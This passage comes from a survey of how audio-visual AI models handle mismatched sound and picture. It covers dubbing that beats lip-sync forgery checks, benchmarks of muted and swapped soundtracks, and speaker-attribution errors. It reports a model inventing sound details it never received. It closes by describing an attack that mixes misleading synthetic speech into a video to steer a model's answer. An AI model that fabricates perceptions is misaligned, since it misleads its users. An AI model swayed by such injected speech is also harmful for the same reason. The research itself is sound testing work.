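In *TBDub*, Li, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) build artificial training pairs. An existing program redraws a genuine clip to fit other speech, and the new model learns to recover the genuine clip from the altered one and the genuine soundtrack. The model therefore always learns to produce a mouth from real footage.

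TBDub is meant for livestreams and computer-generated video, and anyone can download the model. Its fast version produces about seven frames a second on a single graphics processor, so a ten-second clip takes a little over half a minute. According to the team, earlier output tended to have blurred or fused teeth, lips that stuck to teeth, flicker, and a face that slowly stopped looking like the same person. A careful viewer might look for these faults, but the team trained the model to avoid them.

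### What a lip-sync score measures

Developers usually judge how well lips fit a voice with SyncNet, a network that Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman designed to find timing errors in video. Like CLIP, it has two encoders, here one for a few frames of the mouth and one for a short stretch of sound, and it learns to give them similar vectors when they belong to the same moment. To score a clip, the program slides the soundtrack forwards and backwards, measures the distance between the vectors at each shift, and calculates

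*confidence = median distance over all shifts − smallest distance*

Confidence is high if one alignment fits much better than the rest. Liu and colleagues report these averages for 30 clips of people talking:

| Clip | Smallest distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine video with its own speech | 6.67 | 8.72 |
| Same video with other speech, mouth unchanged | 14.48 | 1.28 |
| Redrawn by Wav2Lip, a system from 2020 | 6.97 | 8.78 |
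| Redrawn by VidDub | 5.86 | 10.10 |

The score easily detects a dub that leaves the lip movements unchanged. But VidDub's fakes score higher than genuine video, and even the six-year-old system's fakes score as high as genuine video. Anyone who used a high score as proof of authenticity would trust VidDub's fakes more than real recordings.

One reason is that VidDub learned its lip movements from a network that does much the same job as SyncNet. Its training rewarded mouth movements that such networks can easily match to speech, while real people mumble, turn away and barely open their lips. A low score doesn't prove forgery either, since a narrator's voice over silent footage or a recording delay would also produce one.

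A high sync score doesn't even show that the lips form the right words. Liu and colleagues had a separate lip-reading program transcribe the silent videos. On the same collection of clips, its word error rate was 17% for genuine video and 50% for VidDub, even though VidDub had the better sync score. The lips in other dubbing systems' videos moved at the right moments but were almost unreadable, with error rates of 92% or more. Lip-reading looks like a promising way to catch fakes, but it depends on good footage. On a collection of more varied clips, the error rate was 58% even for genuine video, compared with 75% for VidDub.

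In the study, 15 people also rated the videos, but they compared the dubbing systems only with one another, not with genuine recordings. We therefore can't infer from their ratings how often a viewer would mistake a dubbed video for a genuine one.

In the causal model, redrawing the mouth to match the voice makes the timing and the syllables both indicate a single talker. Even a perceiver who reasoned perfectly from those two cues would conclude that the person on screen had said the words. More careful binding would not prevent this mistake, because the cues are false. Detecting the dub requires other evidence, such as traces of editing, a known sample of the person's voice or a record of where the file came from.

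Forgery detectors that compare sound with picture can look for subtler mismatches than SyncNet does, and some do very well on standard collections of fakes. Trevine Oorloff and colleagues reported in 2024 that theirs was right for 98.6% of the clips in one collection, FakeAVCeleb. But when Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested openly available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, the detectors did far worse than on the older collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both tests predate VidDub and TBDub, which leave less of a mismatch to find.

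## Videos with the wrong soundtrack

A good dub hides the mismatch between sound and picture, but researchers have also tested models on mismatches that a person would notice at once, such as a silent crash or a thud that comes two seconds after a fall. Ordinary videos are of little use for testing whether a model uses the soundtrack. If a dog barks on screen, the model can correctly report barking from the picture alone.

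### Three edits to the same clip

Wen, Mo and colleagues (*When Vision Speaks for Sound*, 2026) began with videos of accidents, such as falls, skiing crashes and breaking objects, because these lead a viewer to expect a particular sound. They edited only the soundtrack, either moving it about two seconds earlier or later, or replacing it with silence or the soundtrack of another video. They rejected replacements that were too similar to the original or obviously unrelated to the scene.

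The models also answered the same questions about the unedited clips. Without these controls, a model that called every clip silent would seem to be very good at detecting silence. In the timing test, the team asked outright whether the sound and picture were synchronized and, if not, which came first. In the other two tests, they asked only for a description of the sound, or of the sound and the picture. GPT-5.4 then sorted the answers into categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

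| Model | Timing: intact | Timing: shifted | Sound present: intact | Sound present: muted | Sound matches: intact | Sound matches: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
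| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |

Gemini reported sound in every intact clip but identified only 13.4% of the muted clips as silent. Ming-Omni was the only model that identified more than a fifth of them correctly. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/142, so the test probably used about 142 videos, which is enough to establish drops in accuracy this large. All six models were available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

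Qwen3-Omni scored 100% for timing on intact clips and 1.4% on shifted ones, as we would expect from a model that answers "synchronized" almost every time. It behaves like a perceiver whose prior probability of a common cause for the sound and picture is almost 1. The full timing test has three versions of each clip (intact, early and late), so this habit earns about a third of the marks. Qwen3-Omni's overall score is 34.3%, the average of 100%, 1.4% and 1.4%. Its perfect score on intact clips is therefore no evidence that it compared the sound with the picture.

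Gemini showed some sensitivity to timing. It labeled about two-thirds of the shifted clips as out of sync, compared with 45% of the intact clips, but it often got the direction of the shift wrong.

The scoring makes some of the drops look larger than they are. GPT-5.4 had instructions to count an ambiguous answer as "synchronized", which is correct for an intact clip and wrong for an edited one. The swap test has a bigger problem. Nobody asked the models whether the sound matched, so a model could describe the wrong soundtrack accurately and still fail because it didn't mention the mismatch. Gemini's 18.3% therefore measures how often it pointed out a mismatch, and we can't infer that it misheard the other clips. The muted clips give clearer evidence, since a model that describes a thud in a silent clip has invented it.

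GPT-5.5 made up details about sound it had never received. The interface the team used passed it only the pictures, so they left the model out of the table. When asked about a clip whose sound was 2.39 seconds late, it replied that the sound of the impact lined up with the fall and that any offset was probably under 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

In an earlier test, *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) silenced one instrument in videos of people playing together. The team told the models that some instrument was muted, then asked whether the silenced one was making a sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 68.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 9.6%. However, the right answer to all 73 questions was "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well whether or not it used the audio. In a second test, the team replaced the soundtrack with birdsong, thunder or another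 background noise and scored the models' descriptions of the picture and the sound out of 5. This test avoids the problem with the swapped clips because it scores the description of the sound itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.66 for the picture and 2.83 for the sound, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 4.32 and 1.02.

### Sound that does not reach the answer

A model might describe the wrong sound because its audio encoder failed to register the real one, or because the language model did not use what the encoder supplied. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using 250 ordinary clips and 250 with a soundtrack that nobody could guess from the picture. The model's descriptions of the sound scored 60% on the ordinary clips and 23% on the mismatched ones. In one mismatched clip, a helicopter flew over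 a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child talking. The model mentioned the child but also called the sound of the helicopter "clear and distinct".

The team then used the logit lens. A language model's final step turns a token's internal state into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to states from earlier layers to see which words already have a high probability. For the audio tokens, it produced words such as "drill", "engine" and "horse", some of them in Chinese. A language model judged that these words captured 61.4% of the sounds, including some that the written answer left out. The paper's abstract places this information in the intermediate layers, but its detailed results show that the words emerge mainly in the last five layers.

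The gap between 61.4% and 23% probably overstates how much the model loses. The first figure measures how many of the real sounds appear somewhere among the decoded words. The second also penalizes invented sounds, so the two would differ even if the answer mentioned everything the audio tokens contained.

Stronger evidence comes from blocking attention. Selvakumar and colleagues prevented the words of the answer from attending to the video tokens, nine layers at a time. On mismatched clips, doing this in the final layers improved descriptions of the sound by about 50% in relative terms, almost to the level for ordinary clips. Blocking the audio tokens in those layers instead made the descriptions up to 50% worse. So the model was using some of the sound, but the picture was interfering with it. On ordinary clips, blocking the audio made descriptions only about 10% worse, even when the prompt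 was "describe what you hear", because the model could work out most of the sounds from the picture.

Blocking vision in late layers also helped in two other models, VideoLLaMA 2.1 and, to a lesser extent, MiniCPM-o 2.6. These results make blocking a useful test of the cause, but it is a poor fix for a model that also has to describe the picture.

The preference for vision may come from training. Selvakumar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model without audio input, the video and the text of each Qwen2.5-Omni answer up to a given word, and had it predict that word. Its top prediction matched 66% of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, and 85% were among its top three. Some agreement is expected, because "the sound of a" narrows the options for any model given a video of a helicopter. But when Qwen2.5-Omni correctly reported the child speaking, it used words that the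 vision-only model did not favour.

Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, offer a somewhat different explanation. In VideoLLaMA 2, they found attention heads in layers 15 to 18 that seemed to help with conflicting sound and picture, but the model's "yes" or "no" did not settle until about layer 25.5. They suggest that the model detects the conflict and then overrides it with an answer it tends to give. If so, the errors come from a bias toward certain answers, and not necessarily from a bias toward vision.

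The evidence for this is much weaker. The internal measurements come from one model, and Sudheer and colleagues say that they are only correlational. An answer could be expected to become readable in a late layer whether or not the model weighed the evidence. To find the heads, the team switched them off one at a time and looked for a change of at least 0.01 in the failure rate on 100 clips, so a difference of one answer was enough. The correct answer was also "no" for 92% of their conflicting clips, so a model that tended to say "yes" would do badly on them without being misled by either input. This may explain why InternVideo2, another model they tested, scored only 27.8% on these clips.

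Placing each frame's audio token next to its visual tokens, and then hiding one input at random during training, changed how often VideoLLaMA 2 answered "yes". But its accuracy on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions stayed between 49% and 50.2%, which is about chance. Putting simultaneous sounds and pictures side by side therefore does not ensure that a model compares them.

Both explanations could be right for different questions. A model that describes a helicopter nobody can hear must be drawing on the picture. But Qwen3-Omni answers "synchronized" whatever the clip contains, so that answer need not come from the picture.

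### What was on screen when the sound occurred

A model can register a sound correctly and still not know what it accompanied. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SyncRA*, separate the two abilities by exchanging parts of a video. They chose four phrases spoken at different times in each of 100 videos, and asked which of four scenes was visible during each phrase. They then exchanged stretches of the sound, the same stretches of the picture, or both. Suppose scenes A, B, C and D fill four windows in order, and a narrator says "heart failure" in the first. Exchanging the first window with the third gives these answers:

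| Version | Window with "heart failure" | Scene visible then |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | A |
| Sound exchanged | 3 | C |
| Picture exchanged | 1 | C |
| Both exchanged | 3 | A |

All four versions contain the same phrases and the same scenes, so a list of what occurred in the video is not enough to tell them apart. This is the same problem as the red square and the blue circle, but with events matched by time. A model that always gives the original answer gets half the versions right, but Xu and colleagues give credit only when all four answers are right. On this measure, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 35.5%, Qwen3-Omni 13.3%, Qwen2.5-Omni 2.3% and Nemotron 0.5%. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

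Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026), in *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, found a similar failure in OmniVinci. They moved each video's soundtrack by 4, 8 or 16 seconds so that a particular sound fell on a different action, then asked the model which action was happening when the sound occurred. The model chose the original action in 34% to 38% of cases and the new one in 23% to 29%. It had no access to the original soundtrack, so either something in the content favoured the old pairing or the model located the sound badly.

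Speech makes it easier to check what the model has recognized. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used cooking videos with narration, which often describes a step before or after it appears on screen. Qwen3-Omni transcribed the speech with a word error rate of about 9%, and its estimates of when people were speaking overlapped by 88% with those of a dedicated speech detector. But when asked whether the described action was happening at that moment, it scored 51.1%, against 50% for guessing. It answered "yes" in every true case and almost every false one. Giving it a written transcript did not help, so misunderstanding the words did not cause the errors.

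Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.2% on the same task. It also scored 93.1% when asked whether the speech described the events in the video at all, and rejected about 90% of the soundtracks taken from other videos. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had flagged only 18.3% of Wen and colleagues' swapped clips. Both the videos and the question were different in that test, and a model may well detect a mismatch that it does not mention unprompted. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 53.9% when it had to say whether the described action came earlier, now or later.

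Another task in *SVHalluc* tests directly for binding errors across sound and picture. For example, if the narrator mentions frying onions while the cook slices tomatoes, the question might be whether the video shows someone frying tomatoes, which combines an action from the speech with an object from the picture. Qwen3-Omni accepted about half of these false combinations. Its accuracy on the whole task was 74.3%, and it rose to 87.1% when Zhang and colleagues removed the sound, so the speech was a source of error. But the model scored 80.3% with the sound and no picture. Many of the questions must be answerable from the wording or the speech alone, so the task is an inexact measure of binding.

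### Training models to use the soundtrack

Wen and colleagues tried to correct Qwen3-Omni with preference training. They supplied two answers to each question and trained the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For a muted clip, for example, the preferred answer is that there is no sound, and the rejected one is a description of the noise a viewer would expect.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the team trained the model on 10,000 preference examples, a mixture of shifted clips and general video questions. Accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. The trained model also made more errors on small offsets than on large ones, as we would expect if it was comparing times. Accuracy on general video tests hardly changed, whereas fine-tuning on a similar mixture without preference pairs had cut one of those scores from 69.2% to 43.8%.

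This training on timing did little for muted and swapped clips. The team had to add examples of both, and the average gain across the three kinds of edit then reached 28 percentage points. If timing kept its gain of about 49 points, the other two gained an average of only about 18 points.

In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) used swapped soundtracks to train VideoLLaMA 2 in two ways. They trained it to favor a description of the actual sound over a description of the picture when the question was about the sound. They also trained it to assign a lower probability to a caption when the soundtrack no longer supported it. Training changed only the layer that converts the audio encoder's output for the language model, and took about three hours on one graphics processor.

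The model's descriptions of swapped sound improved from 13.1 to 30.6 on a standard score for agreement with reference captions. The gain was smaller on AVHBench, a separate set of yes-or-no questions about sounds that the picture might suggest. Accuracy there rose from 74.0% to 79.9%, partly because the model said "yes" less often, and it missed more of the sounds that were present. The method also worked when Baid and colleagues retrained two other models with it. But AVHBench is a mild test of visual dominance, because the pictures hardly misled the models that Selvakumar and colleagues tested, which scored 75.6% with the picture and 73.0% without it.

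### How much of the answer comes from the picture

Accuracy does not show which input a model used. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measure this by combining the pictures and sounds of two clips in all four ways. For each combination, they calculate a margin, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Suppose the question is whether there is a cello sound, and the margins for "yes" over "no" are as follows (these numbers are invented):

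| | Cello heard | Trumpet heard |
|---|---|---|
| Cello seen | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Trumpet seen | −0.5 | −3.0 |

The model answers both mismatched combinations from the picture. Changing only the sound from cello to trumpet lowers the margin by 2.5 in each row, and changing only the picture lowers it by 3.5 in each column. The shortcut index is the picture's share of the total effect:

*shortcut index = |picture effect| / (|sound effect| + |picture effect|)*

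Here the ratio is 3.5 / (2.5 + 3.5), or 0.58. For a question about sound, it should be 0. Ma and Lin found values close to one half in models from two families. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did not remove the picture's effect, because an answer taken from the picture earns the same reward when sound and picture agree. The effect increased when rewards came from a second model that judged how well the first had described its inputs.

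Their repair trains the model on all four combinations. The correct answer follows the sound when the question is about sound, and the picture when the question is about the picture. Each answer is correct for one matched and one mismatched combination, so the model can't determine the answer just by detecting a mismatch. On questions the team had set aside until the end, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. In mismatched clips, the share of written answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 points.

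When Ma and Lin instead taught the model to report mismatches, the index remained about twice as high as with the full method. The same problem could affect Wen and colleagues' approach, which also rewards a model for reporting a mismatch. A model could learn to say that a trumpet does not belong with a picture of a cello and still answer "cello" when asked what is playing.

### Training on time instead of content

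Xu and colleagues' fix, SyncRA, doesn't require edited videos. It applies contrastive training, as in CLIP, to the averaged audio and visual states at one of the model's middle layers. Sound and picture from the same short interval form matching pairs, while those from different intervals of the same video form mismatched pairs. The model trains on ordinary questions about videos at the same time.

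The table shows how often models got all four versions right in the exchange test. The middle column is for models that trained on the same questions without the extra objective:

| Model | Before training | Questions only | Questions and SyncRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.3% | 11.0% | 20.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 35.5% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.3% | 34.0% | 62.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.5% | 6.0% | 16.5% |

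Before this training, Qwen3-Omni's internal states already contained information about time. A simple decoder could estimate when a sound or picture had occurred, with an average error of 9.0 seconds for sounds and 5.7 seconds for pictures. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the times, the error was about 31 seconds. But after training on questions alone, matching an interval's sound directly to the nearest picture state found the right interval only 13.4% of the time. With SyncRA, this rose to 96.9%.

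When the team delayed the sound, the states matched the picture now playing with it and almost never the picture it had originally accompanied. The training therefore aligns sound and picture by time rather than by meaning. This is right for questions like "What was on screen when she said this?", but it would not reveal that the soundtrack came from another video.

The improvement barely shows up in ordinary tests. Two versions of Qwen3-Omni, one trained with deliberately mismatched pairs and the other with correct pairs, scored 78.8% and 79.0% on Daily-Omni, a general benchmark. In the exchange test, they scored 31.0% and 62.5%.

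Jeong and colleagues' method requires no training at all. They run the model on the original clip, on versions with only the sound or only the picture rearranged in time, and on one with both rearranged together. If *s*, *s_A*, *s_V* and *s_AV* are the scores for a possible answer in those four runs, the adjusted score is

*s + α × ½ (s − s_A − s_V + s_AV)*

Rearranging a soundtrack also changes the order of the sounds within it, and the last term corrects for this. If these effects simply add up, the remainder is the support an answer gets from sound and picture occurring together. The method raised OmniVinci's accuracy from 44.3% to 49.8% on questions about which action accompanied a sound. The true gain is probably smaller, because the team chose the strength α by its average accuracy on the same three benchmarks they used for the results. The method also runs the language model four times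 for every word.

### Gains on unseen edits

Some of the gains from training carry over to new videos with the same kind of edit. Wen and colleagues' timing training raised accuracy from 36.8% to 56.4% on a separate collection of shifted clips, a much smaller gain than on their own clips. Ma and Lin's training on musical instruments reduced the picture's effect by 62% in everyday videos with swapped sound, and the share of answers to mismatched clips that followed the sound rose by 18 percentage points.

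There is less evidence for edits of a kind that was absent from training. Timing practice did not help much with muted and swapped clips, which suggests that a model can learn to check one relation between sound and picture without learning to check the others. SyncRA is the best counterexample, because the models had trained only on intact videos before the exchange test. But that test changes only the timing and always contains the right sounds and scenes, so a model could pass it and still describe a thud in a silent clip.

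## Who said what in a filmed conversation

Even when a video's sound and picture are in sync, a model may have to work out which of several people said each sentence. *Who Says What*, by Jihoo Jung, Youngjoon Jang and Joon Son Chung, traces how four small open models do this and where they go wrong. The sound and picture never contradict each other in the test, so visual dominance does not explain the mistakes. The models perceive the speakers and the words but match them incorrectly, which makes this the clearest case of a true cross-modal binding error.

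### From a word to an animal

Each test video shows four animated animals, one in each corner of the screen. They take turns to say one country name each, with the corners and the speaking order chosen at random. One clip goes like this:

| Turn | Word | Corner | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Egypt" | Bottom right | Rabbit |
| Second | "Mexico" | Top left | Panda |
| Third | "Canada" | Bottom left | Monkey |
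| Fourth | "Japan" | Top right | Tiger |

The model has to complete the sentence "Japan is said by the". The researchers found that it does this in three steps. At the word "Japan", it retrieves when that word was spoken in the clip, which was fourth. At the end of the sentence, it converts that time into a place, the top right. It then looks up what is there and answers "tiger". The places work like the position IDs in still images, and the speaking order gives each word a similar ID in time. When asked what the tiger said, the model goes the other way, from the animal to its place, then to a time, then to the word.

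Only the middle step links sound to visuals. The first step matches a written word to a spoken one, and the last matches a place to what the model detects there.

Part of the evidence for these steps comes from measuring how similar the model's internal states were for each pair of 800 questions. If a state records only the speaking order, two questions about the fourth word should produce similar states, even if the words and the speakers' locations differ. If it records only place, the states should be similar when the speakers are in the same corner. In a version with five animals, the states of video-SALMONN2+ at the country name correlated with speaking order at up to 0.52 and with place at up to 0.07. At the last word of the sentence, the correlation with place peaked at 0.47 in layer 20, and the correlation with the animal's identity peaked at 0.83 in layer 23.

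The pattern is less clear for the reverse question. With six animals, the signal for place at the last word peaked at 0.32 and the signal for time peaked at 0.26, although the model should have been switching from place to time by then.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses these signals. For example, in a second clip the tiger might say "Japan" second and the panda "Mexico" fourth. When the researchers copied the state at "Japan" from that run into the original one, the model's preference shifted towards the panda, which had spoken second in the original. When they swapped the animals' corners instead, the patch worked best at the last word of the sentence. When they replaced the tiger with an animal that was not in the original clip, the patch worked best in the deepest layers.

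### The broken link

Without help, the models did badly. Video-SALMONN2+ named the right animal 27.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 29.6%, while random guessing among the four would give 25%. Patching needs a model that usually answers correctly, so the researchers traced the three steps using prompts that stated which animal said each of the other three words before asking who said "Japan". With these prompts, all four models scored above 99%.

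The first step looked the same with and without help in the prompt, but the signal for the speaker's place was much weaker without it. The researchers then inserted average states from the helped runs into the unhelped ones. Supplying the time made little difference, but supplying the place raised accuracy to 51.0% in video-SALMONN2+ and 49.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. So the models had identified when the word occurred, and could often name the animal once they had its place, but they could not reliably use the time to find the place. Even so, supplying the place closed at most a third of the gap to the helped runs.

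The helpful prompts limit what we can conclude about how the middle step works when it succeeds. A model that sees four animals and reads the names of three can answer "tiger" by elimination, without listening. Removing both sound and picture cut accuracy to between 0.06% and 12.5%, which shows that the models needed the clip, but they may not have needed its sound. The shift towards the panda is evidence that they do use the speaking order. But some of the signal for place may come from working out which corner the prompt has not yet covered, as Qwen2-VL does with captions. The evidence for the location of the fault is stronger, because the final patching test measured accuracy on prompts without this help.

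The clips are also much simpler than real conversations. The similarity analysis showed the same pattern more weakly on about 2,000 clips of two people talking, but this check was only correlational.

### Crediting words in reading order

*Uncovering Ordinal-Matching Bias in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, tested models without supplying any answers. It found that three open models tend to match the first word to the first animal in reading order, the second word to the second animal, and so on. In the clip above, this rule gives "Japan" to the rabbit. It gets only "Canada" right, because the monkey happens to be third in both orders.

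The table shows the results when the models had to report what a given animal said:

| Model | Correct | Answers that fit the reading-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26.9% | 70.4% |
| video-SALMONN2+ | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25.9% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0% | 24.6% |

When the speaking order is random, a model that always followed the rule would get one animal in four right on average, and its 25% score would look like guessing.

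To test the cause, the team swapped the coordinates that a model receives for the two top animals and left the picture unchanged. Video-SALMONN2+ then followed the original reading order 39.5% of the time and the swapped order 68.9% of the time. This suggests that in the middle step, where the model has a time and has to find a place, it often uses the number of the turn as the number of the place.

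Bai, Wei and Ma (2026), in *HumanOmni-Speaker*, instead attribute the errors to low frame rates, because most models receive only one or two frames a second and so lose the lip movements that identify a speaker. That cannot be the main problem in the animal clips, because Jung and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on them from 26.9% to 97.0% by fine-tuning it on 400 artificial videos of people speaking in random order. The frames must have contained enough information that the model had not learned to use. A control version trained on the same material, but with people always speaking in reading order, stayed at 25.0% and followed the rule 98.5% of the time.

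Frame rate seems to matter in real footage. Bai and colleagues added an encoder that processes 25 frames a second and compresses the movement in each frame into six tokens. On difficult clips, where no single frame shows who is speaking, the error rate for identifying the speaker was 21.1%, compared with 33.2% for a model that had the same training without the added encoder.

### A box around the speaker

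The repair in *Who Says What* gives the middle step to an active speaker detector, a separate program that compares faces with the sound to decide who is talking in each frame. It draws a red box around that person, and the prompt explains what the box means. The researchers also fine-tuned each model for fewer than 300 steps on 400 artificial videos with boxes.

They tested the method on AV-SpeakerBench, or AVSpeaker, a set of 3,212 multiple-choice questions about people talking, and on questions from *SocialOmni* (2026) about who is speaking:

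| Model | AVSpeaker: no box | Box | Box and fine-tuning | SocialOmni: no box | Box | Box and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.86% | 45.59% | 48.79% | 38.95% | 41.90% | 44.25% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 49.41% | 50.34% | 51.77% | 46.05% | 50.00% | 49.70% |
| video-SALMONN2+ | 44.74% | 44.65% | 49.10% | 43.49% | 43.89% | 49.62% |

Without fine-tuning, the gain on AVSpeaker is tiny. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it is 0.73 percentage points, or about 23 more correct answers out of 3,212. If the box switched more than about 140 answers between right and wrong, a net gain of 23 could be due to chance.

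As a control, the researchers drew the box around someone who was not speaking. Accuracy fell to 44.77%, slightly below the score with no box, and a box in a random place lowered it to 44.52%. The model seems to have mostly ignored the box, though the researchers conclude that the box helps because it marks the right person. A model that relied on the box should do much worse when the box marks the wrong person, but this one lost only about three answers. Changing the box's colour from red to green added another 0.36 points, half as much as the box itself had added.

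The test may be part of the reason. According to *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), 621 of the AVSpeaker questions are about the pitch, speed or loudness of speech, and a model can only partly answer those by knowing who is talking.

Fine-tuning helps more, but much of that gain does not depend on the detector. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 46.89% on AVSpeaker after fine-tuning on videos without boxes, which accounts for about half of the total improvement. The random-order training by Jung and colleagues, which also uses no boxes, brought the same model to 48.4% on AVSpeaker and 54.8% on SocialOmni. That is about as good as the result with boxes on AVSpeaker and over ten points better on SocialOmni. The two training sets differ in other ways, but teaching the model to match speech to speakers itself looks more promising than marking the speaker in the video.

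### The strongest models on real conversations

Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *See, Hear, and Understand*, built AVSpeaker from films, interviews, game shows and other videos. People answered 93.74% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73.04%. Gemini 3 Pro now ranks first among the models on the *AV SpeakerBench project page*, with 77.62% overall. On recognizing speakers, it scores 79.86% and people score 93.13%. Nguyen and colleagues examined five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on each of the 12 tasks and found that most came from mishearing something or getting the order of events wrong, so misbinding doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

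*DiaDem* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiaDemBench, a test with 1,039 clips of up to 20 seconds. The model describes each clip in its own words. A scoring program matches the sentences it quotes to the real ones, then checks whether each has the right speaker. Three of the researchers averaged 97.9 out of 100 for identifying speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.6, Gemini 3 Pro 63.1 and the team's own model, also called DiaDem, 65.9, though its training had rewarded it for doing well on these same measures.

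A sentence that the model leaves out lowers both the speaker score and the transcription score, so the difference between them is a better sign of misattribution. These are Gemini 3 Pro's scores for clips filmed in a single shot:

| People speaking | Speaker score | Transcription score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Two | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| Three or more | 40.5 | 56.5 |

The speaker score is almost the same as the transcription score when there is one speaker, but 72% of it when there are three or more. Each matched sentence adds at most one point to the transcription score, so the model gave the wrong speaker, or a description that did not fit the right one, for at least about 28% of the sentences it quoted recognizably. The transcription scores may be too high, since *DiaCap* (2026) found subtitles in 598 of the clips and blurred them so that models could not read the dialogue.

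Bai and colleagues sorted their clips by whether an obvious cue, such as a close-up or a microphone, identified the speaker. When choosing among four descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 5.5% of the clips with such a cue and 30.5% of those without one. A model may therefore score well on ordinary footage only because the camera is pointing at the speaker.

The models also rank differently on different benchmarks. On SocialOmni, Qwen3-Omni scored 75.25% when the speaker was visible and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.78%, but Gemini 3 Pro did better on AVSpeaker. Most models on that test identified speakers better from the sound alone, so it may be a poor measure of how well they match voices to faces. Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may do better on all of these tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely failed on the animals, but they speak one word at a time and never interrupt each other.

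### Meeting notes and video evidence

A meeting transcript can have every word right and still be useless as a record if it attributes those words to the wrong people. Suppose Ana says "I will send the contract Friday" and Ben says "I never agreed to that price", and the model swaps the speakers. According to the transcript, Ben now has a task he did not accept, and Ana objected to a price she may have proposed.

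Bai and colleagues use an error rate that reflects this:

*error rate = edits needed to correct each speaker's words, added up / total words spoken*

In the example, both sentences have six words and begin with "I", so each person's transcript needs five substitutions. That is 10 edits for 12 words, an error rate of 83%. An ordinary word error rate that ignored the speakers could be close to zero. On the paper's clips of conversations, Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 36.6% and Qwen3-Omni-Flash had one of 82.9%. The paper's own model had a rate of 47.1%, which fell to 21.0% when calculated without regard to who was speaking.

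Common scores for meeting transcripts are less strict. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports an error rate of 17.2% on AliMeeting, a collection of recorded meetings, against 53.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the scorer matches the model's speaker labels to the real people in whichever way gives the fewest errors, so a transcript that swapped Ana and Ben throughout would lose no marks for the swap. The score measures how well a model keeps voices apart, but gives little evidence of whether it matches each voice to the right name or face. Even keeping voices apart is hard in some meetings. *MS-Bench* (2026) found more confusion between speakers when voices were similar or people took turns quickly.

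The developers of Qwen3.8-Omni also describe agents that use it to write minutes, pick out tasks, send emails and start coding what people asked for in a meeting. Such an agent might remind Ben about the contract, or email a customer in his name, before anyone has read the minutes.

Attributing a line to the wrong speaker can also lead a model to invent further facts. In an example from *Who Says What*, a woman asks a man what is wrong, and he replies, "There's something I haven't told you, Mary." Qwen2.5-Omni swapped the speakers, then inferred that Mary was the man's name and that the woman had been hiding something from him. With the box, it assigned both lines correctly.

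In a criminal or employment case, the same swap could turn a witness's question into a suspect's admission. Someone who checked the transcript by searching the recording for the sentence would find it word for word and might assume the transcript was right. They would have to see who was speaking, which may not be possible if the speaker is off screen. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SocialOmni fell from 46.78% to 36.73% when the visible person was not the one talking, and a face detector cannot locate a speaker whose face is not in the frame. Chen and colleagues warn against using their model as the only source for legal transcripts or evidence without thorough human checking.

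## Misleading speech added to a video

A voice in a video may come from someone in the scene, from a narrator, or from audio added later. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, mixed synthetic speech into the soundtracks of videos and left the frames unchanged. The speech suggested a randomly chosen wrong answer to the question the model was about to be asked. In other versions, they put the suggestion on the frames as text, like the misleading labels in still images, or typed it into the prompt.

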